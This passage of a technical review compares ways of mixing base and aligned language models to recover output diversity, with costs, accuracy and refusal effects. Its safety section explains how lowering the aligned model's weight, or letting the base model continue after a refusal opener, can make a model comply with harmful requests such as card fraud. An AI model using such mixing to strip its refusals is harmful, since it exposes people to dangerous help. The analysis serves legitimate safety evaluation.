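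Another experiment suggests that the strongly changed tokens aren't the only ones that matter during training. When Meng and colleagues gave extra weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Favoring the tokens that were changing least raised it to 44.9%, which would be surprising if learning depended only on a few critical tokens.

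### Training that adds ability

LIMA's success with 1,000 examples was the original evidence that alignment is superficial. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that this evidence depended on measuring which answers people preferred. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising beyond a small set of examples, approximately as D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and the task.

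They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of GSM8K test questions correctly, and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24%. A judge that rewards a conversational style can therefore make 1,000 examples look sufficient when the model still gets most answers wrong.

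Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to separate style from reasoning. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and with the full training set. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that post-training teaches only style. Their correlations are less convincing. On mathematics, total mistakes had similar r² values with reasoning errors (0.98) and formatting errors (0.93), and each value came from only a few versions of one model.

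Accuracy can still rise because a model uses its existing knowledge better. In the same study, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. Fine-tuning on reasoning questions that contained nothing about those events raised the model's accuracy on direct questions about them from 8% to 32%. That training couldn't have added knowledge of the events, so it must have helped the model guess or use related knowledge.

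*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replies to such objections with a more exact version of the hypothesis. It defines a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with the help of that model's weights:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given weights θ

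A program's length includes any prompt, training examples or weight changes it contains. The hypothesis is that many tasks that need a long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it. A score that keeps improving with more data doesn't refute this, because a program can be longer than LIMA's 1,000 examples and still be tiny compared with the model.

The experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some tasks. But getting the best available performance from a pretrained model could take megabytes or gigabytes, while post-trained models reached the same level with far shorter programs. So post-training made it much easier to obtain strong performance that pretraining had already made possible. No one can calculate the shortest program exactly,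 so these lengths are upper limits on its size.

This definition answers the objection, but it no longer implies that post-training teaches only style, and a short program can change the probabilities at every position. It also supports Nudging less than one might expect. Nudging inserts few words, but its program includes the weights of a small aligned model, which take up about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

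### Returning layers to their base weights

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) tests whether particular layers cause the loss of variety. Its method, Selective Layer Restoration, replaces a block of consecutive layers in the aligned model with the same layers from the base model. This produces a single model of the original size.

Testing every block on stories would be slow, so they chose the block with a simpler task. They used 40 prompts that asked for a random digit or letter from a stated range, such as a whole number from 0 to 5. Quality was the total probability of the valid characters. Diversity was the entropy among them, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Both come from a single next-token distribution, so they didn't need to sample any answers. For each model, they considered the blocks that kept at least 90% of the aligned model's quality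 and chose the one with the highest diversity. The search took between 30 minutes and an hour on one A100 processor.

They then tested each restored model on 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, and sampled 128 answers per question. In a published example, the aligned Llama model named Yellowstone all eight times, while the restored version named eight different parks. The comparison also included a model made by averaging the base and aligned weights across all layers. In the table, precision is the share of answers that were correct, and the last three columns give the share of all listed correct answers that each model produced at least once.

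| Model | Restored layers (counting from 0) | Precision, aligned → restored | Found by aligned model | Found by averaged weights | Found by restored layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12–17 | 98.6% → 96.8% | 20.4% | 28.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12–27 | 99.9% → 97.8% | 8.6% | 12.4% | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17–27 | 99.4% → 97.8% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 30.7% |

Restoring layers more than doubled the number of different correct answers and lowered precision by about two percentage points. It also worked better than raising the temperature. At temperature 1.5, the aligned Llama model found 32.9% of the answers, still well below the restored model's 46.1% at temperature 1.

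On jokes, poems and stories, restoring layers raised diversity, measured as the average distance between answers' embeddings, by 42.5% and lowered quality, as scored by a language model, by 2.1%. Averaging weights raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. Qwen's diversity scores for stories are identical to its scores for poems, which looks like a copying error. Without Qwen, the average diversity gain from restoring layers is still about 39%, so the error hardly affects the conclusion.

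Zhang and colleagues also report that restoring layers raised Llama's single-attempt accuracy on mathematics problems from 4.5% to 15.4%. But they used only problems that the aligned model had failed under greedy decoding, and almost any model that behaves differently should solve some of those. Averaging weights also raised accuracy, to 13.6%. A test on all the problems would show whether restoring layers improves reasoning or just fixes some mistakes while introducing others.

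Comparing blocks of six layers in Llama suggests that the location of the restored layers matters. Restoring the first six left the share of answers found at 20.1%. Restoring the last six raised it to 27.4% but reduced precision to 90.1%. Restoring the chosen block in the middle did much better on both measures.

The same comparison for Qwen can't be right as published. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so layers 12 to 27 are also its last 16. The chosen block and the "late" block should therefore give the same model, but the paper reports a precision of 97.8% for one and 69.5% for the other. At least one of these results must come from different layers than the paper states.

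Even without Qwen, the results are good evidence that some layers matter more than others for variety, but they don't show that the loss of variety is stored in those layers. Base weights might instead disturb the rest of the aligned model least when placed in the middle layers. The chosen blocks also range from 6 of Llama's 32 layers to more than half of Qwen's, so the effect isn't equally concentrated in every model.

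Restoring a block of layers chosen on the task of producing one random character also made whole stories more varied. The restored layers must therefore affect probabilities in many different contexts. This supports the whole-distribution view more than the idea that a few fixed words, such as greetings, cause the loss of variety.

### Averaging weights compared with averaging logits

Selective Layer Restoration is an extreme form of weight averaging. Let λ(k) be the share of the aligned model's weights in layer k:

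weights(k) = λ(k) · aligned weights(k) + (1 − λ(k)) · base weights(k)

Ordinary weight averaging uses the same λ in every layer. Selective Layer Restoration sets λ to 0 in the restored layers and 1 everywhere else.

Averaging weights differs from averaging logits because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Suppose a network computes a logit by multiplying two weights. Both weights are 1 in the base model and 3 in the aligned model, giving logits of 1 and 9. Averaging the logits gives 5, but averaging the weights gives 2 × 2 = 4. The two methods would nearly agree if the models' weights differed very little. In a deep network, differences between the two methods can build up from layer to layer.

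The DeRa paper also tests averaging weights in its Zephyr-7B experiment. This was workable and avoided running two models, but it scored worse on MT-Bench than averaging logits. The formula that links λ to the training penalty applies to probabilities, so a model with averaged weights isn't guaranteed to match a retrained one.

These results don't show whether restoring layers is better or worse than mixing logits. Zhang and colleagues compared restoration with weight averaging but not with logit mixing. The Zephyr test measured quality but not variety, and it used a fine-tuned reference model where Zhang and colleagues used the base model. A direct comparison would need to run all three methods on the same pair of models, varying λ for weight averaging and logit mixing, and the number of restored layers for restoration.

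### Which training stages fit each view

The view that post-training changes only a few token positions fits reinforcement learning on checkable problems best. Most next-token distributions hardly change, and swapping a small share of tokens is enough to gain or lose most of the improvement. But those tokens affect reasoning as well as style, and the base model isn't always uncertain where they occur. A router for such a model should therefore use disagreement between the two models instead of relying on the base model's confidence alone.

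Supervised fine-tuning fits the whole-distribution view better. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, it changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did. It also caused most of the narrowing in the pipeline where story prompts had a branching factor of 4.05. Fine-tuning reduced that figure to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then reduced it to 2.17. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3, fine-tuning also removed more variety than DPO did.

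The pattern isn't universal. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, but in the 13-billion version the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. DPO and PPO are also the methods for which mixing has a mathematical justification, since both derive from the objective with a KL penalty. That justification doesn't determine how many positions change, because a reward can change token probabilities at every position or only where an answer goes in a particular direction.

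The layer results can't yet be attributed to a particular stage of post-training. Zhang and colleagues compared finished chat models with their base models, so restoring layers undid supervised fine-tuning and preference training together. Repeating the search on the checkpoints that the OLMo developers publish for each stage would show whether the same layers matter at every stage.

To separate the few-positions view from the whole-distribution view, researchers could measure both models' entropy on the same text. Let h(m, t) be the average entropy of model m's next-token distributions over text written by model t. The total narrowing then splits into two parts:

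h(base, base) − h(aligned, aligned) = [h(base, base) − h(base, aligned)] + [h(base, aligned) − h(aligned, aligned)]

The first bracket measures how much more predictable the aligned model's text is under the base model than the base model's own text. The second measures how much more concentrated the aligned model's next-token distribution is than the base model's when both continue the same text. If a few early tokens lead to predictable text, the first bracket should account for most of the narrowing, and the second should come from a small number of positions. If post-training sharpens the whole distribution, the second bracket should be large and spread over much of the answer.

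The calculation needs only a set of answers from each model and one pass of the base model over the aligned model's answers. Repeating it with different layers restored would show which layers sharpen the distribution and which mainly change the path.

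## Effects on refusals, accuracy and reliability

Post-training makes a model's answers less varied, but it also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, stay on topic and stop when an answer is complete. Methods that bring back the base model's variety can weaken these behaviors.

### One request at four mixing weights

Liu and colleagues illustrated DeRa by giving Zephyr-7B one request for help with card fraud at four values of λ.

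| λ | Equivalent training penalty | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite (reference model alone) | Complies with a list of steps |
| 1/6 | Six times the original | Disapproves of crime, then offers a general overview anyway |
| 1 | The original | Warns firmly against it |
| 10 | One tenth of the original | Gives a warning in broken text |

Zephyr's reference model had already learned from demonstrations to answer as an assistant, yet it complied with the request, which suggests that the firm warning came from preference training. Mixing the models can strengthen safeguards or weaken them, and here a weaker mixture produced a hedged reply that still helped. This is a single request chosen as an illustration, so it can't establish refusal rates.

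Lowering λ to get more variety carries some of this risk. Suppose one token decides between refusing and complying, and the aligned model refuses a certain request 99% of the time while the reference model refuses it 10% of the time. At λ = 0.5, geometric mixing gives refusal odds of √(99 × 1/9), or about 3.3 to 1, so the mixture refuses 77% of the time. People who want variety also draw several answers, which raises the chance that at least one complies. With ten answers, that chance is about 10% for the aligned model and 93% for the mixture.

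### Refusals and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who developed a safety method called AlignBeam, build on this finding. If it is right, it has consequences for BACo, although these are inferred and have not been tested.

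BACo always takes the first token from the aligned model, which should help preserve refusals, but one token may not determine whether the response is a refusal. "I cannot" and "I can" both begin with "I", and BACo-P takes the next word from the base model if that model's prediction is uncertain.

In a similar test in AlignBeam, Chawla and colleagues used an aligned model to influence the start of answers from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which then continued alone. Influencing only the first token raised refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 17.5% to 30.4%. Influencing three steps raised them to 92.7%. BACo returns to the aligned model throughout an answer, so it probably keeps more refusals than the one-token version.

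Words the base model writes later in an answer carry a different risk, because the answer can open with a refusal and then comply. Chawla and colleagues saw this with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with no training in refusal, when they influenced only the first six tokens, and they had to extend the influence to the first 20. An answer can also start innocently and turn harmful after a few words from the base model. The aligned model would then have to refuse partway through, where its safety training may have had little effect.

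Wang and colleagues did not measure refusals or harmful content in their tests of BACo, so the tests don't show how much BACo reduces safety. In the paper's impact statement, they acknowledge that more diversity could amplify harmful output where safeguards are missing. They advise using BACo with standard content filtering or moderation, and say the method is meant for open-ended writing, not for high-stakes or safety-critical work.

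Wang and colleagues also warn that training a model for diversity can compromise its safety by changing its output distribution. BACo doesn't change either model's weights, but it does change the distribution of the final text, so the warning applies to it too.

### Borrowing refusals from a safer model

Combining the two models can also make answers safer. In a test by Fei and colleagues, GPT-4o rated Nudging's answers to safety-critical requests safer than the base model's and about as safe as those of aligned models. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that "sorry" and "cannot" are among the tokens that post-training changes most. Gan and colleagues argued from their test on insecure code that Nudging cannot help where the base model is confident about harmful text.

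AlignBeam addresses models that lost their safety training when developers specialised them in medicine or finance, as well as models that never had any. It adds guidance from a small aligned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Chawla and colleagues call the anchor. The two models usually have different vocabularies, so AlignBeam translates between them:

1. The program takes the anchor's 50 most likely next tokens, turns each into text and looks the text up in the main model's vocabulary.
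2. If the text matches a single token there, that token's score is α · p_anchor + (1 − α) · p_main. The default version drops text that needs several tokens, about 12% of the anchor's tokens for models from different families. The program then rescales the scores to sum to one.
3. The three highest-scoring tokens each start a candidate answer. The program extends each candidate with the highest-scoring token until the mixed opening is six tokens long, or 20 for the mathematics model.
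4. The main model finishes all three candidates alone. A small judge, which is another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rates their harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the program returns the safest.

Chawla and colleagues call step 2 logit mixing, but the formula averages probabilities. It also excludes every token outside the anchor's top 50, so the anchor limits the main model's choices even at α = 0.

Because the program extends each candidate with the top token, a modest α can be enough to produce a refusal. Suppose the anchor gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.80 and "Sure" 0.01, while the main model gives them 0.02 and 0.60. At α = 0.25, "Sure" has the higher combined probability, at 0.45 against 0.22. At α = 0.5, "Sorry" is ahead, at 0.41 against 0.31, and raising α further doesn't change the choice. In the experiments, AdvBench refusals rose from 41.2% at α = 0.1 to 94.4% at 0.5, then levelled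 off.

The main tests used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The table gives results for the Llama-3.1-8B base model. The last two columns show how often a separate judge model rated the answer harmless.

| Test | Requests | Refused, base alone | Refused, AlignBeam | Judged harmless, base alone | Judged harmless, AlignBeam |
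|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful | 17.5% | 94.4% | 52.5% | 98.3% |
| HarmBench, standard | Harmful | 15.0% | 79.6% | 49.1% | 91.6% |
| Sorry-Bench | Harmful | 10.9% | 61.4% | 34.9% | 74.3% |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful, disguised | 13.3% | 19.7% | 21.5% | 30.1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 11.0% | 22.3% | – | – |
| XSTest | Mixed | 5.6% | 40.0% | – | – |

Neither measure is ideal. The judge counts incoherent text as harmless, which makes the base model seem safer than it is. The refusal rate counts any answer that contains one of 22 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I do not". Zephyr's hedged reply at λ = 1/6 would therefore count as a refusal, because it begins "I do not condone", but the opening of its firm warning at λ = 1 contains none of the phrases. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the anchor, the refusal rate on AdvBench was only 7.1%, yet the judge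 rated 99.6% of the answers harmless.

AlignBeam also refuses more requests that it should answer, with the rate doubling on OR-Bench-Hard. Chawla and colleagues also treat the 40.0% on XSTest as excessive refusal, but that figure appears to cover all 450 prompts, some of which are unsafe, so some of those refusals may be correct. A separate run with the same settings gave 24.4%, a larger difference than changing the random seed produced. OR-Bench-Hard is therefore clearer evidence of the increase on harmless requests. The moderation that Wang and colleagues recommend for BACo has a similar drawback. On the same Llama model, filters based on the safety classifier LlamaGuard raised AdvBench refusals to 99.4% but refused more than a third of the OR-Bench-Hard requests.

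When Chawla and colleagues replaced AlignBeam's anchor model with that model's base version, AdvBench refusals fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, but much of AlignBeam's gain remained. They credit the remaining gain to the search over three candidates. Another possible explanation is that this base model already refuses some harmful requests, since Qwen3-8B-Base, another base model from the same developer, refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests without help. Llama's base model refused 17.5%. Letting a base model write may therefore reduce safety much more in some model families than in others, and most of BACo's tests used Llama.

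Adding AlignBeam to an already aligned model can make it less safe if the safe model used as the anchor is worse at judging difficult requests. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of WildJailbreak answers judged correct fell from 62.2% to 52.0%, a drop too large to be explained by sampling error with 1,315 prompts. WildJailbreak hides harmful requests inside longer stories or scenarios, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that the anchor disrupted the larger model's own reasoning about them. Results on AdvBench and HarmBench hardly changed because they were already near the maximum.

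Accuracy on ordinary questions seems to fall only slightly, by 0.4 points in both school mathematics and medicine. But Chawla and colleagues measured this drop with a single candidate and no judge, while the safety results above used three candidates and a judge.

### Stopping early and continuing unfamiliar text

Each model in a switching method has to continue text it might never have written. Wang and colleagues say that the aligned model may end the answer too soon, while the base model may repeat itself or produce long lists.

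Answers stop early more often as the router gives the base model more of the text. In one published example, one of ten answers to a request for a joke read only "Here's one for ya." The router switched models after those words, and the next model did not continue. In the story about a girl and her dog, the versions at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.6 also stop before anything happens.

BACo's stopping rule prevents the base model from ending an answer by itself, so the remaining early endings must occur where the aligned model also predicted the end of the text. The rule doesn't prevent an answer from running too long, because the text continues if the base model is generating and samples another word where the aligned model predicts the end.

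Wang and colleagues note that early stopping can help by cutting off an answer before it becomes repetitive or goes off topic. They suggest detecting truncated answers by their length and regenerating them. This should work for stories and emails, but not for a request to name a job, where a four-word answer can be complete. Discarding short answers would also bias the sample towards long ones.

These failures don't appear to outweigh the benefits in conversation. On MT-Bench, BACo's Coverage was 0.681, compared with 0.320 for the aligned model at varying temperatures. However, Coverage averages over many answers, so a high score doesn't help a user who receives only one answer and finds it broken.

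### Whether base-written words add factual errors

Nudging offers the most direct evidence because the base model writes about 90% of the text. Its averages across Fei and colleagues' 11 benchmarks are strong, but they include mathematics and symbolic puzzles. The table covers only the six tests of general knowledge and common sense, with averages calculated from the published scores.

| Model family | Small aligned model alone | Nudging | Large aligned model |
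|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 47.2% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 57.7% | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| OLMo | 39.7% | 45.9% | 52.8% |

Nudging scores 3 to 9 points below the large aligned model in every model family. The scores don't show which words caused the errors. The base model may have stated false facts, or the small aligned model may have started some answers badly. By contrast, the proxy-tuned Llama 2 model was more truthful than the chat model, but proxy-tuning adjusts every token, while Nudging leaves most of the base model's words unchanged.

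The evidence on BACo's accuracy is more limited. Its mathematics test checks whether answers are correct. NoveltyBench includes factual requests, such as naming an African capital, but Wang and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model and perplexity, which do not check whether the named city is a capital.

BACo-P's rule could plausibly add factual errors. A base model can be uncertain because it doesn't know a fact, and the threshold can't distinguish this from uncertainty over a request with many valid answers, such as naming any holiday destination. Suppose a question asks for a year. The base model gives the right year a probability of 0.30 and ten wrong years 0.07 each, while the aligned model gives the right year 0.60. With γ = 0.4, BACo-P uses the base model because its highest probability is below the threshold. Without a top-p cut-off, the answer is then right 30% of the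 time instead of 60%.

### What repeated answers say about confidence

Varied answers to a factual question can also suggest that a model is guessing, for example when it gives ten different years in ten attempts. Semantic entropy, one of the diversity metrics used to test BACo, can therefore serve as an uncertainty score, with a low score suggesting that the model may know the fact. But a model that gives the same answer ten times scores zero whether that answer is right or wrong.

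In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu tested how well such uncertainty scores detect wrong answers. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the 40% of TruthfulQA questions where all ten answers fell into one cluster when grouped by wording, sampling-based scores had an AUROC of 0.500. This is true by definition, because those questions all get the same score.

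A test on 200 questions, including ones whose answers formed several clusters, is more informative. Liu grouped the answers using language models of three sizes that judge whether one statement implies another, and the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.51 each time. The low AUROC may come partly from grading errors, which push it towards 0.5. A language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed only moderately with TruthfulQA's reference answers (κ = 0.487).

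Token entropy averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens it writes, so it needs only one answer. It scored 0.603 on the single-cluster questions but only 0.52 on TruthfulQA as a whole, and in half of the 24 subject categories it tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. It worked better on GSM8K, scoring 0.724, and answering only the half of the problems with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%.

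Liu argues that preference training removes variety between answers while leaving much of the uncertainty within each one. In the Zephyr line, average token entropy fell by 34% after DPO, from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776, and the average number of clusters fell by 14%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but these figures don't suggest that DPO preserved token entropy better than variety.

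Bringing back the base model wouldn't automatically fix semantic entropy. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave many different answers to almost every TruthfulQA question. A score that is high for every question is as uninformative as one that is always zero, because a useful score is low when the model can answer correctly and high when it can't.

When the models are combined, the user's choice of γ or λ also affects how much the answers vary, so the same question could look certain at one setting and uncertain at another. Anyone using semantic entropy to judge certainty would have to fix the setting and check the scores against known answers. Wang and colleagues count higher semantic entropy as a success and don't test whether it predicts errors. In switching methods, token entropy also depends on which model generated each word. Scoring every finished answer with the same model would remove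 that inconsistency, but that model would have generated only part of the text it scored.

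## Computing cost, access and other ways to get varied output

Combining two models takes more memory and computing than running one, and it requires access that developers don't always provide. Several other methods add variety with the aligned model alone, or use the base model without running both models at once.

### Where the cost comes from

A model makes one forward pass through all its layers for each token it generates. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text, it caches intermediate results for every previous token. Two models need two sets of weights and two caches, because each model's weights produce different intermediate results from the same text.

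For short answers, the weights take up far more memory than the cache. Llama-3-8B's weights occupy about 15 GiB at 16 bits per parameter. Its cache grows by 128 KiB per token, so a 400-token answer adds about 50 MiB.

Mixing needs both models' probabilities to choose each token, so both models must make a pass at every step. Switching can avoid some of these passes. If one model writes ten tokens alone, the other can then read all ten in a single pass. This is much faster than ten separate passes because small jobs spend most of their time moving the weights from memory to the processor, and a single pass moves them only once. For a 200-token answer with runs of ten, the second model would need about 20 passes instead of 200.

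The saving is harder to achieve when the router needs information from the model that isn't writing. BACo-P checks the base model's uncertainty at every word, even though the aligned model writes most of them. The program could let the aligned model write ahead, have the base model check the whole passage in one pass, and discard everything after the first word that should have gone to the base model. Wang and colleagues propose a version of this based on speculative decoding, but their prototype doesn't use it.

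Short runs waste much of the text written ahead. One version of Nudging has the base model write 16 tokens at a time and discards those after the first uncertain position. Fei and colleagues give an upper limit on the share of base-model tokens discarded:

D = L / (1/R + L − 1)

L is the number of tokens written ahead, and R is the nudging model's share of the final text. With Llama 2, R was 15.7%, which gives a limit of 75% on the share of tokens discarded, and the program discarded 73%. With Gemma 2, R was 5.5%, and the program discarded 48%. Writing four tokens ahead instead of 16 would lower the limit for Llama 2 to 43% but require more frequent checks.

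### Measured time and memory

Wang and colleagues timed BACo and several alternatives on one 80 GB A100 processor. The table's last column gives an estimate of answer length, calculated by multiplying average time by average speed.

| Method | Seconds per sample | Tokens per second | Peak memory | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | 9.8 | 40.0 | 15.1 GiB | 392 |
| BACo | 22.9 | 19.2 | 29.2 GiB | 440 |
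| Logit ensemble | 25.5 | 20.1 | 30.1 GiB | 513 |
| In-context resampling | 90.5 | 4.1 | 15.5 GiB | 371 |
| Paraphrase prompting | 117.9 | 3.3 | 15.1 GiB | 389 |

BACo takes 2.3 times as long per answer as the aligned model and uses nearly twice the memory. It finishes sooner than the logit ensemble only because its answers are shorter. The ensemble is slightly faster per token, so the prototype gains no speed from switching between models instead of mixing their logits. The ensemble's times had a standard deviation of only 0.5 seconds, which, together with the estimated length of its answers, suggests that nearly all of them reached a limit of 512 tokens.

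Nudging has a much smaller overhead than BACo. When Llama-2-7B-chat nudged Llama-2-70B and both models kept their caches, Fei and colleagues measured 0.87 times the throughput of the 70B model alone, or about 15% more running time. The equivalent figure for BACo is 0.48. These figures can't show which switching rule is more efficient, because Nudging added a model one-tenth the size of the main one, while BACo added one of the same size. The experiments also used different processors, and Nudging's baseline was the large base model, not an aligned model.

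A rough count suggests that the small size of the nudging model explains most of the difference. Suppose a 200-token answer has 20 nudges, and the nudging model writes all 16 lookahead tokens each time. Those 320 small steps take about as much compute as 32 steps of the 70B model, which would reduce throughput to 200/232, or 0.86, of the 70B model's rate alone. Mixing runs the small model once at every position, which would take the equivalent of only 20 large steps, so nudging's lookahead can use more compute than nudging saves by skipping positions.

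Another of Fei and colleagues' results seems to conflict with this. Nudging took 286 seconds to answer 100 mathematics questions, while averaging took 3,026 and proxy-tuning took 5,330. All three programs called the models through an interface without caching, so every call reprocessed all the earlier text. Averaging called each model for every token, while Nudging made about a tenth as many calls. The comparison shows how much time frequent calls to a remote model take, and the gap should be much smaller when the models run locally with caches.

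### The cost of ten answers

People who want variety usually need several answers, and the methods differ in how much computation each additional answer takes. Plain sampling and BACo generate each answer independently. In-context resampling generates each new answer in the same conversation, with the earlier answers in context so that the model can avoid repeating them.

| Method | Ten answers, one after another | Ten answers in parallel, ideal case |
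|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | 98 s | about 10 s |
| BACo | 229 s | about 23 s |
| In-context resampling | probably about 90 s | not possible |

The published 90.5 seconds for in-context resampling probably covers the whole conversation of ten answers, with the speed calculated from the last answer only. At the aligned model's normal speed, 90.5 seconds is enough for about 3,600 tokens, or ten answers of the estimated length. If it covered only one answer, ten would take 905 seconds.

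On that reading, in-context resampling is more than twice as fast as BACo when answers are generated one at a time. BACo is faster if the processor can handle all ten together, because the answers then share each pass over the weights. The ideal times assume that generating ten answers together takes no longer than generating one, so real times would be somewhat higher.

Developers could also reduce the memory that two models need by training the aligned model as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the base model. The program could then keep one full set of weights in memory and switch between the two models by turning the adapter on or off. This would still require a second forward pass, and it works only if the aligned model was trained this way. Selective Layer Restoration and the trained version of Flexible Realignment avoid both the extra memory and the second pass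 by producing a single model, but the user can't then change the balance for each request.

### What access the methods need

Mixing and proxy-tuning need the full next-token distribution from every model. Anyone who downloads the weights can compute it, but commercial interfaces usually return probabilities for only a few tokens. Fei and colleagues give five as the usual maximum. Proxy-tuning combines three models, and their top-five lists may have no token in common.

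Switching between models needs less information. Nudging uses only the base model's top-1 probability and some text from the nudging model, and BACo's punctuation and function-word rules need no probabilities. But each model still has to continue a partly written answer, which not every chat interface allows.

Mixing and proxy-tuning also need models with matching vocabularies, but switching at word boundaries doesn't. Even a base model and its aligned version can split punctuation or rare words differently, so these pairs need the word-boundary rule too. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' thinking mode, so their results don't cover models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering.

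The base model may be the hardest requirement to meet. Olmo's developers publish checkpoints from each training stage, and base versions of Qwen3 are available at 8 and 14 billion parameters. However, Alibaba's Qwen3 release in April 2025 did not include a base version of its largest model, which has 235 billion parameters. OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 only in post-trained form. Because availability can differ between sizes in the same family, a user has to check the exact model. A switching method could use a base model from another family instead, as some of Nudging's tests did, but BACo's tests of base models used only matching pairs.

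### Changing the sampling rule

Min-p sampling adds almost no computation and works with any model whose probabilities are available. With the cut-off set at one-tenth of the top token's probability, only Hawaii remains in the aligned model's summer trip distribution. Raising the temperature to 5 first lets all four tokens pass, including the unwanted line break. Min-p can make a high temperature safer, but it can't separate a good alternative from a bad one with a similar probability.

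The evidence for min-p is disputed. Its developers claimed that it improved both quality and diversity over older rules such as top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the original human evaluations and found omitted data and incorrect statistical tests. In their reanalysis, min-p did not beat the older rules on quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. It also had no advantage on benchmarks when every rule had the same number of settings to tune. But min-p may still help a little in some settings. In Wang and colleagues' repetition test, 8% of generations with min-p fell in the low-similarity range, compared with 5% with top-p.

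### Asking for a distribution in words

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt, so it works with closed models. For example, the user asks for several jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of variety to typicality bias, a tendency for the people who rate answers to prefer familiar text. Preference training then teaches the model to produce the most typical answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss in the Think version of Olmo 3, before preference training began.

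A model may be able to describe a distribution even when it can't sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model should have answered 5 in 70% of calls and 4 in the other 30%. It answered 5 in all 200 calls. In another test, the model answered opinion survey questions as if it were a person with given characteristics. For 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Asking for the whole distribution in one reply avoids this problem, because a program can then make the random choice.

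Asking a model to state probabilities with its answers may add little to simply asking for many answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two requests on simple questions with many valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers each model covered when it could list up to 100.

| Model | Place of the instruction | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
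| Llama 8B | Ordinary prompt | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B | System prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary prompt | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | System prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |

Asking for probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the other. Moving the instruction from the system prompt to the ordinary prompt helped every time. The original form of verbalized sampling, which asks for probabilities and uses a system prompt, covered fewer answers than a plain list requested in the ordinary prompt. Both approaches suit short answers better than long ones, because a single reply has limited room for ten complete stories.

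### Drafting with one model and refining with another

BARE, a method designed to create training data (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025), also combines a base model with an aligned one, but one draft at a time. The base model writes a complete draft after seeing three examples, and the aligned model then improves it while keeping its main idea.

When one model writes a draft and another refines it, the two don't have to run at the same time, so they can take turns on the same processor and have different vocabularies. The refining model can be a closed one, such as GPT-4o. Drafting and refining together take about as long as BACo if the draft and the final version are the same length.

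The base version of Llama-3.1-70B wrote more varied school mathematics problems than the aligned version, with an average embedding similarity of 0.313 compared with 0.421. Refinement hardly changed the base model's figure. To test how useful the problems were, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1B Llama model on 1,000 of them and measured its accuracy on 500 GSM8K questions. The model scored 21.8% before this training.

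| Model writing the draft | Unrefined | Refined by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Refined by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B base | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| Aligned model | 17.8% | 25.4% | 30.8% |

The unrefined score in the second row is for drafts from the aligned Llama model. In one place, the paper gives the 29.8% result as 32.8%.

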